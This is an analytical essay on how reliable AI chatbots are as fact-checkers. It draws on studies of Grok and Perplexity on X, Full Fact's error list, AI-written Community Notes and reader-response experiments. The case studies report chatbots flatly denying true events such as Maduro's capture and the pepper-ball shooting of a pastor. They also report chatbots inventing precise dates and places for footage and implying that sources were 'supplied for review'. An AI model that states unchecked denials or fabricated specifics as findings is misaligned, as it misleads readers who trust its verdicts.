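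A similar agreement rate doesn't make Grok as reliable as a professional, because agreement rates, like accuracy figures, give every mismatch the same weight. The raters could choose "false", "uncertain" or "true". Two fact-checkers may differ on a true post because one chooses "uncertain" until there is a second source, while Grok may differ from both because it chooses "false".

The experts' agreement with one another was 59.3%, which also limits what this method can measure. If one fact-checker rates a post true and another rates it uncertain, a chatbot's answer of "uncertain" counts as either a false "unverifiable" verdict or proper caution, depending on which expert is the reference.

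Uncertainty also explains much of the disagreement between the bots. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both assessed and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6%. In the remaining third, at least one bot must have given an intermediate rating. The two bots often disagree about whether a claim can be settled at all, which is another reason for caution about using Perplexity's judgements to decide whether Grok's mixed verdicts were justified.

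### Errors that Full Fact collected

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began a trial in February 2026 that recorded individual chatbot mistakes. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Google's Gemini, then asked again after the article appeared. In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors.

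Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Each error is an entry in the published list, and one entry can cover mistakes by up to four models about the same claim. The list is still detailed enough to sort the errors by direction.

| Direction of the error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted or false statement added | 34 | An AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real |
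| True statement or genuine footage denied | 4 | Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales |
| False claim accepted by two models, recent footage called old by another | 1 | A video of a fire in Glasgow |

Two of the four denials concern the same clip of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which Gemini 3.1 Pro called AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its check. The clip was genuine but circulated with a false caption, so the model may have been right to reject the caption but for the wrong reason. In the remaining denial, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. It said this only in the second round, in an answer that corrected an earlier mistake.

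The Glasgow video is the only case in the list where chatbots clearly mistook recent footage for old footage. Gemini 2.5 Pro dated it to October 2024. ChatGPT accepted the false claim that it showed Tel Aviv and gave the same month, an Israeli news outlet and a street name. Such details can make an outdated-data explanation look verified.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly traced images to earlier events in two more cases, once to the 2023 Burning Man festival and once to a 2020 parish council meeting. In both cases, it had avoided the false claims about the images that Grok accepted. Four models made the opposite mistake, accepting a video of a London march from September 2025 as footage of a march in May 2026.

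Full Fact asked mostly about false claims, so the chatbots had fewer chances to deny a true claim than to accept a false one. The totals of 34 accepted falsehoods and 4 denials of true claims therefore don't show that chatbots rarely make the second kind of error.

Suppose a chatbot rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones, so it is twice as likely to get a true claim wrong as a false one. If 8 of 100 claims are true, the share in professional fact-checkers' verdicts, it would on average wrongly reject 1.6 claims and wrongly accept 9.2, nearly six times as many. If 50 were true, roughly the share on X, it would wrongly reject 10 and wrongly accept 5.

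### The companies' objections

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but objected that the trial had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT product. Full Fact had used the API, which lets developers connect their own programs to a model. OpenAI also thought it mattered that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures and videos themselves.

If ChatGPT couldn't open a link, it had no picture to examine, so the trial may be poor evidence of how well it recognises fake images. The trial is still some evidence of overcommitment, because a model that can't see a picture should say so rather than guess "real".

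Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that doesn't represent how most people use AI. Full Fact had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and explained that it sampled several versions because it can't tell which one people get in an app. Google's objection that the models were out of date applies better to the two 2.5 models than to 3.1 Pro, which also made some of the errors.

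Google added that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them again. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when Full Fact's articles could already have been online for Gemini to find. In Full Fact's second round, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or a miscaptioned campaign video answered correctly once the fact check was available. Google's test therefore can't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day, before either Gemini or a reader could find a published fact check.

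The models sometimes repeated mistakes even after Full Fact's checks were online. Six of the 39 entries come from the second round, and five of those six repeat earlier mistakes. Full Fact doesn't say whether the models failed to find its articles or found them and still gave the wrong answer.

The API and the public product may behave differently, as the companies say, but the public product isn't necessarily better. In the earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment about Grok.

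### What AI-written notes do well

The strongest favourable evidence from public use comes from a field test of AI-written Community Notes. Users of X can attach a short note with sources to a post they consider misleading. X displays the note only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who usually disagree with each other. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to write notes.

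Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI fact-checking program on posts that users had flagged from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Further checks removed notes with broken links or opinionated wording. The program wrote no notes on 29.0% of the posts because people seemed unlikely to find them misleading, and none on another 6.9% because it had too little evidence.

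Li and Bakker compared 1,614 published AI notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from people who had no part in designing the test. Raters could call a note helpful (1 point), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Among politically moderate raters, human notes scored about 0.79 and AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. The AI notes' advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, according to the published estimates.

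A stricter comparison uses only people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time. Otherwise, they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time. This advantage is small, but it was measured on a working platform with volunteer raters, many of whom probably had no wish to see the AI succeed.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap largely to timing. An AI program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually appeared later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human ones, 0.21 against 0.18.

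Better sourcing seems to explain part of the AI notes' advantage. Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful said it had good sources in 58.2% of cases for AI notes and 51.2% for human ones. The program cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, who linked to other posts on X far more often than the program did. By contrast, about seven in ten of Grok's replies to doubting users named no source. A language model can evidently find and cite decent sources when its developers design the task around doing so.

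The ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy. Among raters with criticisms, about the same share marked AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%) as incorrect. They were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, therefore describes the notes as "broadly helpful" and makes no claim about how many were correct.

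The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that their program had no detection tools, such as reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. Models had similar trouble in Full Fact's list, where at least one model called a fabricated or edited picture or video real in 17 of 39 entries. The AI notes did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where reliable sources are plentiful.

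This test does not clearly measure either of the two errors. Nobody checked whether the 6.9% of posts set aside for lack of evidence really were impossible to settle. Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in Wack and Warren's sample were accurate, but under the rules of Community Notes, X never displays such notes. A program that correctly finds a doubted post to be true therefore cannot publish that finding and gets no credit for it in the field test.

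Displayed notes give some indication of why two fact checks of the same post disagree. Wack and Warren found 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and used a language model to classify each note's objection. In 98 notes, the objection was that the central claim was false, and in 54 it was to the framing, missing context or a minor detail. Only 10 notes said that the post had been accurate when written but had since become outdated. No human checked this classification, but if it is roughly right, an agent that attributed these disagreements to outdated data would nearly always be wrong.

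### A comparison without "cannot tell"

The answers a study allows can also hide both errors. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) asked five leading models to label each of 1,000 claims "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false". People had submitted the claims to Lenz, a fact-checking service. The five models did not all choose the same label on 67% of the claims. Lenz published the study in May 2026 and, because it sells fact checks, has an interest in showing that ordinary chatbots are unreliable.

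None of the four labels let a model answer that it could not tell. Some of the models could not search the web, and one of the claims was that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the only correct answer for a model without search was that it could not verify this. The models split between "true" and "false". We can learn from their disagreement how they guess when forced to, but very little about how they would behave if they could abstain.

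Posting as kostaj (2026) in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, an online discussion of the study, Jordanov explained that the models could originally choose an "abstain" label. Some used it heavily, seemingly to avoid hard questions, so Jordanov removed it. Those abstentions would have been more informative than the forced answers. People could then have looked for evidence on each claim to separate justified abstentions from false "unverifiable" verdicts.

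In the revised version of Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, released in August 2026, all five models could search the web, explained their reasoning and chose from five labels, with "mixed" in the middle. They still disagreed on 63% of the claims, though usually by only one step, such as "true" versus "mostly true". "Mixed" meant partly accurate and partly inaccurate, so a model that had found nothing still had no suitable label.

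Lenz left out "abstain" this time, reasoning that a user who gets no judgement has no result to use. But a reporter who learns that the model found no record of the *Maren*'s inspection knows to phone the port, while a forced "false" may lead them to drop a true story. The revised test asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10, which could in principle have warned the reporter, but the models rated 76% of their answers at 9 or 10.

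## Cases in which true reports were called unsupported or old

Surveys of thousands of posts rarely show why a chatbot rejected a particular true report. Studying a single case can show this if we know what happened, which sources were online at the time and exactly what the chatbot wrote. The record is fairly complete for a pastor hit by a pepper ball in 2025 and for the capture of Venezuela's president in 2026, but less complete for the other cases below.

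### The pastor hit by a pepper ball

On 19 September 2025, the Reverend David Black of the First Presbyterian Church of Chicago joined a protest outside a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) building in the suburb of Broadview. Agents on the roof fired pepper balls, projectiles that release an irritant. FOX6's *Video shows federal agent shoot Chicago pastor in head with pepper ball* describes footage in which a pepper ball hits Black in the head and he falls. Meisel (2025) reports in *Restrictions on federal immigration agents’ use of riot control weapons extended indefinitely* that pepper balls hit him at least seven times, twice in the head.

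The story was easy to find by early October. Baptist Standard's *Faith-based protesters say ICE threatens religious freedom* (2025), a Religion News Service report of 8 October, describes the shooting. Snopes, a fact-checking site, confirmed that a photograph of an agent spraying Black in the face was real, as listed in Van Zandt's *MBFC's Daily Vetted Fact Checks for 10/10/2025* (2025). A Homeland Security official had also responded on X, accusing Black of making a rude gesture at her and her boss, according to The Daily Beast's *Pastor Tells How ICE Targeted Him With Pepper Shot to the Head*.

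Factually nevertheless published two articles that found no support for the story. A single developer created the site in November 2024, according to *Factually*, a profile by Media Bias Fact Check, which rates news outlets. Visitors type in a question, and language models search the web and write an article with linked sources. The blogger aphyr found both articles while collecting sources for an essay, and quoted them.

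The first fact check addressed whether ICE agents had shot a pastor with pepper balls "in October in Chicago". It called the claim "not supported by the available materials supplied for review". The closest incident it found was a pepper ball hitting a television reporter's vehicle in late September.

The second question was who the pastor was. Factually answered that no credible reporting in "the provided materials" identified a pastor, then suggested who might be promoting a "pastor-victim narrative". It dated its sources from September to November 2025, so it must have written the article in November or later, more than three weeks after the Religion News Service report.

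According to aphyr, Factually runs at most three queries and gives only the top nine pages to a language model. If the articles describe those pages correctly, none of the pages mentioned a pastor being hit, so the error began before any model weighed the evidence. The queries are unknown. The wrong month in the first question may have misdirected the search, but the second question named no month and got much the same answer.

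The models then gave too much weight to the pastor's absence from the search results. The search had returned only nine pages, far short of the complete list of incidents that would have made this absence good evidence against the story. It may have looked like a success because the pages covered ICE operations, protests by clergy and people hit by pepper balls.

### Whether Factually's wording was accurate

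One might still defend Factually's answers as literally true, since they describe only "the available materials". If none of the nine pages mentioned the shooting, those pages did not support the claim.

aphyr considers this defence and rejects it, because choosing sources is an essential part of fact-checking and Factually chooses its own. That seems right. "Supplied for review" suggests that somebody handed over a file and asked for an opinion on it. The phrase does fit the position of the model writing the article, which receives its pages from another part of the program, but the reader supplied nothing except a question. "Three searches returned nine pages, and none of them mentions a pastor being hit" would have been just as accurate, and the reader could have seen how little Factually had looked at.

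A better defence of the first article is that the question was wrong to say "in October in Chicago", because agents hit Black in Broadview in September. Word&Way's *At Bay Area Protest, a Second Pastor Is Shot by Federal Agents* (2025) reports that an immigration agent hit another pastor, Jorge Bautista, in the head with a pepper round on 23 October, but that was in Oakland, California.

This defence would justify an answer that corrected the month and named Black, as a fact checker who knew all this would have done. Factually instead offered the reporter's vehicle as the closest incident, so it evidently hadn't found a September shooting and then ruled it out because of the date.

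It doesn't apply to the second article, because that question named neither a month nor a city. By then, the question may have fit three pastors. Word&Way's *Baptist Pastor Shot in Leg by Officer During All Saints’ Day March* reports that a pepper ball also hit Michael Woolf at a protest in the Chicago area. Listing several candidates would have been reasonable, but the answer speculated about who was promoting the story. That was unreasonable because it treated the story as false, which a lack of sources cannot show.

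A careful checker might have had one real reservation, about whether the shot came from an ICE agent. FOX6 attributes it to a "federal agent", while the Religion News Service report refers to ICE agents. Factually doesn't raise this point in the passages that aphyr quotes.

The evidence for the shooting is strong. Besides the video, there is Black's court testimony from November. The judge wrote in *Opinion and Order* (Ellis, 2025) that the government had not rebutted anything in the declarations or testimony of the plaintiffs, who included Black. An appeals court vacated the judge's injunction in March 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Journalist shot with pepper balls at Illinois ICE facility protest*, but that doesn't affect the video. The evidence for what Factually wrote is weaker because it comes from one critic's quotations and description, although the profile of the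 site describes a similar process.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED magazine asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces parts of WIRED's report.

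Gemini got the news right. Claude at first denied the event, then searched the web and corrected itself. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting or official records supported the question's premise.

Reliable reports were already available. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus names the *New York Times*, Reuters and the Associated Press among the news organisations a system could have consulted. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, and WIRED had asked him to explain the errors.

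Both chatbots also explained to the user why he might believe the claim. ChatGPT suggested sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or confusion between sanctions and military action, and Perplexity suggested misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A model can produce such explanations for any surprising claim without looking anything up, even though they sound like the result of an investigation.

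ChatGPT's statement that nobody had captured Maduro was false. The word "invaded" could be disputed, since the raid did not lead to an occupation.

Perplexity has a slightly better defence, because it wrote that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". But that date applies only to the statement that he was president. Perplexity also stated, without a date, that there had been no invasion that resulted in his capture, which was false when it wrote it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) criticises the answer for implying that the user had been misled, but is too generous in calling it technically accurate because of the date.

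### Old training data or a missing search

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024, so the model could not have learned about the raid. Marcus similarly argues that a language model on its own never has information from after its training.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disputes this explanation in the CJR article. On 5 January, its researchers put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search.

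Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automatic routing system uses signals from the question and its context to decide whether to search. Chatbot companies don't publish how these systems work. The Tow Center thinks the system may skip a search when the model's training data isn't enough to answer the question.

WIRED and the Tow Center are partly answering different questions. Old training data explains why an answer from memory would be wrong, and a missing search would explain why ChatGPT answered from memory. The Tow Center's point about search is more useful because the cutoff alone can't explain why some chatbots failed and others didn't. Any model running on the morning of the raid had finished its training before it, yet Gemini and Claude still answered correctly.

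The 5 January retest is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ChatGPT denies the event with the same probability *q* each time someone asks. The chance of a denial followed by a correct answer is

P(denial, then correct answer) = *q*(1 − *q*)

This is 25% when *q* is 0.5, so an unchanged system could easily produce both results. But other people reported correct answers sooner. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED's test and found that OpenAI "had apparently already patched" the problem. A commenter on Slashdot wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all gave up-to-date answers that afternoon. The chance of one denial followed by three correct answers is *q*(1 − *q*)³, which is at most about 11%. This is weak evidence that something changed within hours, although people who try a chatbot casually may not report every result.

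The retest also doesn't prove that ChatGPT failed to search on the first morning. It could have searched and found too little, or found the news and still answered from its training data.

| Possible cause of ChatGPT's denial | Could it explain the later correct answers? |
|---|---|
| Its training data ended in September 2024 | Not alone, because the cutoff was probably the same on 5 January |
| It did not search | Yes, if the router's decision varied or OpenAI changed the router |
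| It searched but found too little | Yes, because more pages about the raid appeared |
| It found the news but trusted its memory | Yes, if the growing coverage eventually outweighed its memory |

OpenAI's record of that morning's searches could distinguish between the last three possible causes. Without that record, a missing search is the most likely cause, but this is unconfirmed.

Perplexity explained its own error differently. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that it devoted less computing power to the answer and may have relied on old data. If this is true, the error began before any model evaluated the evidence, as in the pastor case. It would also be a bad way to handle breaking news, because a startling event may look suspicious and so get the least checking, even though it needs careful checking.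 But this is a company's explanation of its own failure, and it doesn't make clear whether Perplexity searched at all. If it didn't, it had no basis for describing what credible reporting and official records supported.

The two sides also disagree about who is responsible. WIRED advised readers to remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objects that users can neither see nor control the signals that determine how a chatbot handles their question. It calls the failure a product defect, because the companies advertise live search. The Tow Center has the stronger case, because OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will decide when to search, which gives a user little reason to expect an answer from 2024.

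WIRED tested each chatbot with one question, and nearly everything written about the answers comes from its report. CJR, Marcus and Slashdot all quote the same outputs from WIRED, so they are not independent confirmation.

The problem had already appeared in July 2024, when the *Washington Post* asked chatbots about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump five hours after it happened. According to Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*, ChatGPT called the reports misinformation, and Meta AI answered that it had nothing credible about an attempt. Meta AI's answer was poor, but it was closer to "I found nothing" than to a denial. Microsoft's Copilot tended to have the correct information fastest, according to an NZ Herald report that appears to describe the same test.

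The errors about Maduro may have continued after the first day. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, includes a long conversation in which ChatGPT apparently disputes his capture. The transcript is the user's own and nobody has verified it, so it deserves much less weight than WIRED's test.

### When a denial becomes a source

Two web pages about WIRED's test went further than the chatbots and wrongly said the raid was invented. msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), dated 4 January, describes the capture as a fabricated event that WIRED used to test the chatbots, and calls ChatGPT's denial "factually correct". The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* also refers to "a fabricated scenario" and credits ChatGPT with disagreeing with a false premise. The cause of the mistake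 is unknown in both cases.

Both pages get the test result backwards because they treat the attack as invented, which makes ChatGPT appear to pass. A careful reader could have noticed a problem from the msinformationtech page alone. It says Gemini cited 15 sources, including the *Guardian*, for the supposedly fictional attack, but doesn't explain why newspapers would have covered something that never happened.

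An agent that searches for Maduro's capture might retrieve such a page along with the news reports and conclude that the sources disagree. If it then preferred the newest source, it would dismiss the first reports as out of date and choose the fictional version, because the msinformationtech page is dated a day after the raid.

Tracing the claim to its origin works better. Both pages are presented as summaries of WIRED's reporting, which treated the capture as real. Neither page contains other evidence that the event was invented, so the apparent conflict comes only from a mistake about what WIRED wrote.

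Factually's articles could make a search misleading in the same way. When aphyr looked up "pepper ball Chicago pastor" on the search engine Kagi, a Factually article was the second result. Another fact-checking agent using that search might have taken Factually's failure to find the story as evidence that the story was unsupported. One poor search could then look like two separate investigations that reached the same result.

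### Real footage called a joke or an old clip

After the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Perplexity's account on X denied that it had happened, and the chatbot Grok called video of the killing a joke edit.

In the first minutes, it might have been fair for Grok to answer that it couldn't confirm the video was genuine. Calling the video an edit is a separate factual claim that needs evidence, such as an unaltered original. No such evidence could have existed, because nobody had edited the video. Grok may have treated the event as improbable and given the most familiar reason why a shocking video might be fake.

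Grok wrongly said that a video of the February 2026 attack on an Iranian school was from Pakistan in 2014. People do recirculate old footage after attacks, so this kind of explanation is often correct, which makes it easy to give without checking.

Grok's claim that the video came from 2014 is also easy to test. A single copy posted before February 2026 would have proved Grok right, but a similar-looking video from another attack would not. Grok must either have mistaken different footage for an earlier copy or given the date without finding one. Its guess looked like research because it included a precise place and year, as with the Glasgow fire video on Full Fact's list of errors.

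Even a correct date for the video would not have shown whether the report was true, because people often attach old footage to true reports. A checker who finds that the footage is old but doesn't check whether the event took place can end up calling a true report false.

### Ratings that changed after the agent read the bill

Sometimes an agent rates a claim without opening the decisive source, even though it is available. In a tax fact check from April 2026, three of the agent's five ratings changed after it read the text of the bill. The bill is the primary source for what a tax proposal contains, so the agent should have read it before giving any rating. News articles may describe an earlier draft or leave out an exception that decides whether a claim is true.

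This case is a self-report, and the change alone doesn't prove the new ratings were better. A model may revise its answers simply because someone asked it to look again. To check for this, someone could ask the agent to reconsider its ratings without the bill, then repeat the test with the bill attached. If the ratings changed only in the second test, the bill's text would be the likely reason. An independent reader would still have to judge which ratings the bill supports.

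### Why the cases do not give an error rate

One well-documented case can prove that an error happens, and several can also show that it happens in different ways. For example, Factually searched and missed the story, while ChatGPT may not have searched at all. A larger search budget might have helped Factually, but it would not have helped a chatbot that never searched.

WIRED's test doesn't measure how often chatbots deny true breaking news. Two of the four chatbots gave wrong final answers, but WIRED chose one extraordinary event and asked one question about it within hours. A test on an election result or a football score might have produced no denials.

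People also notice these errors mainly when they already know the truth. WIRED's reporters knew about the raid before they asked. aphyr had read the original reporting on the pastor and still had a moment of doubt when seeing Factually's articles. If an agent wrongly reported that nothing supported the *Maren*'s failed inspection, hardly anyone would know enough to complain.

The published cases concern famous events, for which good sources are unusually easy to find. Errors may be more common for obscure events, where a search is more likely to miss the one source that settles the claim. But published cases can also make the error look more common than it is, because people rarely write about the many times a chatbot confirms a true report.

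A lack of published cases is equally hard to interpret. When Media Bias Fact Check rated Factually "Mostly Factual" on 20 November 2025, it listed no failed fact checks. That may mean only that the reviewer had not heard of any. When a list of errors depends on complaints, nobody knows what share of the errors it includes.

To estimate how often an agent wrongly rejects true reports, researchers would need to choose a sample of true reports before knowing the agent's answers, covering both obscure and famous events. They would put each report to the agent and save its searches. If the agent wrongly rejected 5% of true reports, a random sample of 300 would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of that rate. The saved searches would also show whether the agent had missed the decisive source, misread it or never looked for it.

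## How readers respond to an uncertain or mistaken AI verdict

A wrong verdict misleads only readers who take notice of it. Researchers find out how many do by showing people the same claims with and without an AI's verdict and comparing what they believe.

### The experiment with ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 US participants the same 40 political news headlines. Half were true and half false, and half favoured each party. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

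Both groups had four conditions. In the control condition, participants saw only the headlines. In the "forced" condition, ChatGPT's answer always appeared below the headline, and in the "optional" condition, participants could click to see it. In the fourth condition, participants saw fact checks that a person had written, but didn't learn who wrote them.

The researchers had collected ChatGPT's answers in January 2023 by telling it they had seen the claim and asking whether it was likely to be true. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 without web search.

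| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses these data, counts "unsure" as a mistake and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. Without the unsure answers, ChatGPT was right on 21 of 25 headlines, or 84%. Nearly all the unsure answers were about true headlines, which neither figure shows.

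The main outcome was discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. A reader who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines (60%) and 6 of the 20 false ones (30%) has a discernment of 30 points. If a fact check persuades her to believe three more true headlines, her discernment rises to 45. If it instead makes her doubt three more headlines of each kind, she believes 45% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones, so her discernment is still 30 even though she has become more suspicious.

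Participants in the forced condition had 4.5 points less discernment than the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, so ChatGPT's answers may have had no overall effect. In the optional condition, the difference was 0.3 points. The human fact checks raised discernment by 18.06 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. The human fact checks also improved sharing decisions by 8.98 points, while ChatGPT's answers had almost no effect on sharing decisions.

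The average hides two harmful effects. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points.

Everyone saw all 40 headlines, so we can calculate how much these six contributed to the overall result. The four true ones lowered average belief in true headlines by 12.75 × 4/20, or 2.55 points. The two false ones raised average belief in false headlines by 9.12 × 2/20, or 0.91 points. Together they account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts might have offset the loss, but the paper reports no significant benefit from them.

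The result for "unsure" is the weaker of the two. It comes from only two headlines, its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points, and the researchers had not included the breakdown by verdict in the analysis plan they published before the experiment. The paper reports no significant change in belief for the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about.

The human fact checks are also hard to compare directly with ChatGPT's. The researchers added them in 2024, at the request of reviewers, a year after testing the other groups. The human fact checks were always right, opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", and commented on the publisher's reputation. ChatGPT was wrong or unsure about 17 of the 20 true headlines. The 18 points are therefore evidence that clear and correct verdicts help, not that people prefer a human fact checker to an equally good AI.

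In the optional condition, people who looked at ChatGPT's answer were more likely to believe false headlines than people who didn't look. The gap was 29 points even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. People chose when to look, so the gap doesn't show that the answers caused the belief. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation. An optional fact check may therefore do little for the readers who most need it, even when it is correct.

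### What carries over to newer systems

The error rates don't generalize, partly because that version of GPT-3.5 is no longer available. The true headlines were also more recent than the false ones, which made them harder to judge for a model that relied on its training data.

The reactions to the verdicts are more likely to hold today, because they concern readers. But people had little experience with chatbots in March 2023, when the researchers tested the ChatGPT conditions, and may react differently now. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, which removed at least half of the participants in each group for which figures were recorded. Ordinary readers probably pay less attention to the explanation under a verdict than the remaining participants did.

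No exact replication with a current model seems to exist. The closest newer test is *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which let 705 US adults question a working chatbot about recent political headlines. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and opened every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One version drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and both had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. The two versions labelled 80% to 91% of the true headlines correctly, compared with 15% for ChatGPT in the older experiment.

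Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, talked to the chatbot, and then rated their trust again. Everyone in the first study used both versions of the chatbot, while participants in the second chose one. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
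| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong "false" verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. This fits the 12.75-point fall in the older experiment. It is the best-supported finding here because it appeared in both experiments, which used very different systems.

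The results for "unverifiable" verdicts are less consistent. On true headlines, they lowered trust in one study and slightly raised it in the other. The chatbots gave wrong and "unverifiable" verdicts on at most a fifth of true headlines, so these averages come from a small part of the data, and not all of the changes were statistically significant. He and colleagues also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from people thinking again.

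In both studies, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty had raised belief in them in earlier work. He and colleagues suggest three reasons their results differ overall from the earlier ones: their chatbot could search and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people could ask the chatbot questions instead of reading a screenshot. The search could also explain the difference on false headlines, because a failed web search is stronger evidence against a claim than a gap in a model's memory.

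The phrasing also differed, with ChatGPT's unsure answers often beginning with words like "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support. And because ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, readers may have taken an unsure answer to mean that a headline had passed the check. Wack and Warren describe a similar effect in a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, where warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. If this was the cause, belief should also have risen for the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, but the paper reports no significant rise.

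A correct AI verdict can also reverse a reader's mistaken doubt. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reproduces a conversation with a participant who was 60% confident that an authentic news item about voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake. After the AI answered that outlets such as the *New York Times* had reported the vote, the participant was 100% confident that the item was real. A reader who changes their mind that much would presumably also be strongly swayed if the AI wrongly reported finding nothing. The study also found that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true news from false, so they leave readers no better prepared to catch a later AI mistake.

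### Trust and the name of the bot

*@Grok Is This True?* includes a preregistered experiment in which 1,592 US participants saw fact checks by Grok or Perplexity. The fact checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs, and the researchers describe the effects as comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checking. These results are closer to those of He and colleagues than to those of the older ChatGPT experiment. But the average effect doesn't show how people reacted when the bot was wrong or undecided.

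Democratic and Republican participants responded differently to a fact check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The same study found that users who ask Grok for fact checks on X are much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and that the reverse is true for Perplexity. A bot's public image may therefore affect both who asks it and who believes it.

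Other experiments suggest that the particular name matters more than whether an AI wrote the text. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study of 955 people in which counterarguments worked equally well whether participants thought they came from an AI or from a human expert. A study by He and colleagues found that a chatbot's perceived politics had only a small effect, and only on true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people had less confidence in a news article labeled as generated by ChatGPT. Readers may accept an AI more readily as a critic of a claim than as a reporter, but no study here compares the two roles.

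Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, notes that far less is known about how the public views AI fact-checking tools than about how it views human fact-checkers. Glauser reports that X users submitted far fewer Community Notes after Grok launched there in March 2025, which could mean that people treat the bot as a substitute. This is weak evidence of trust, because the drop may have had other causes.

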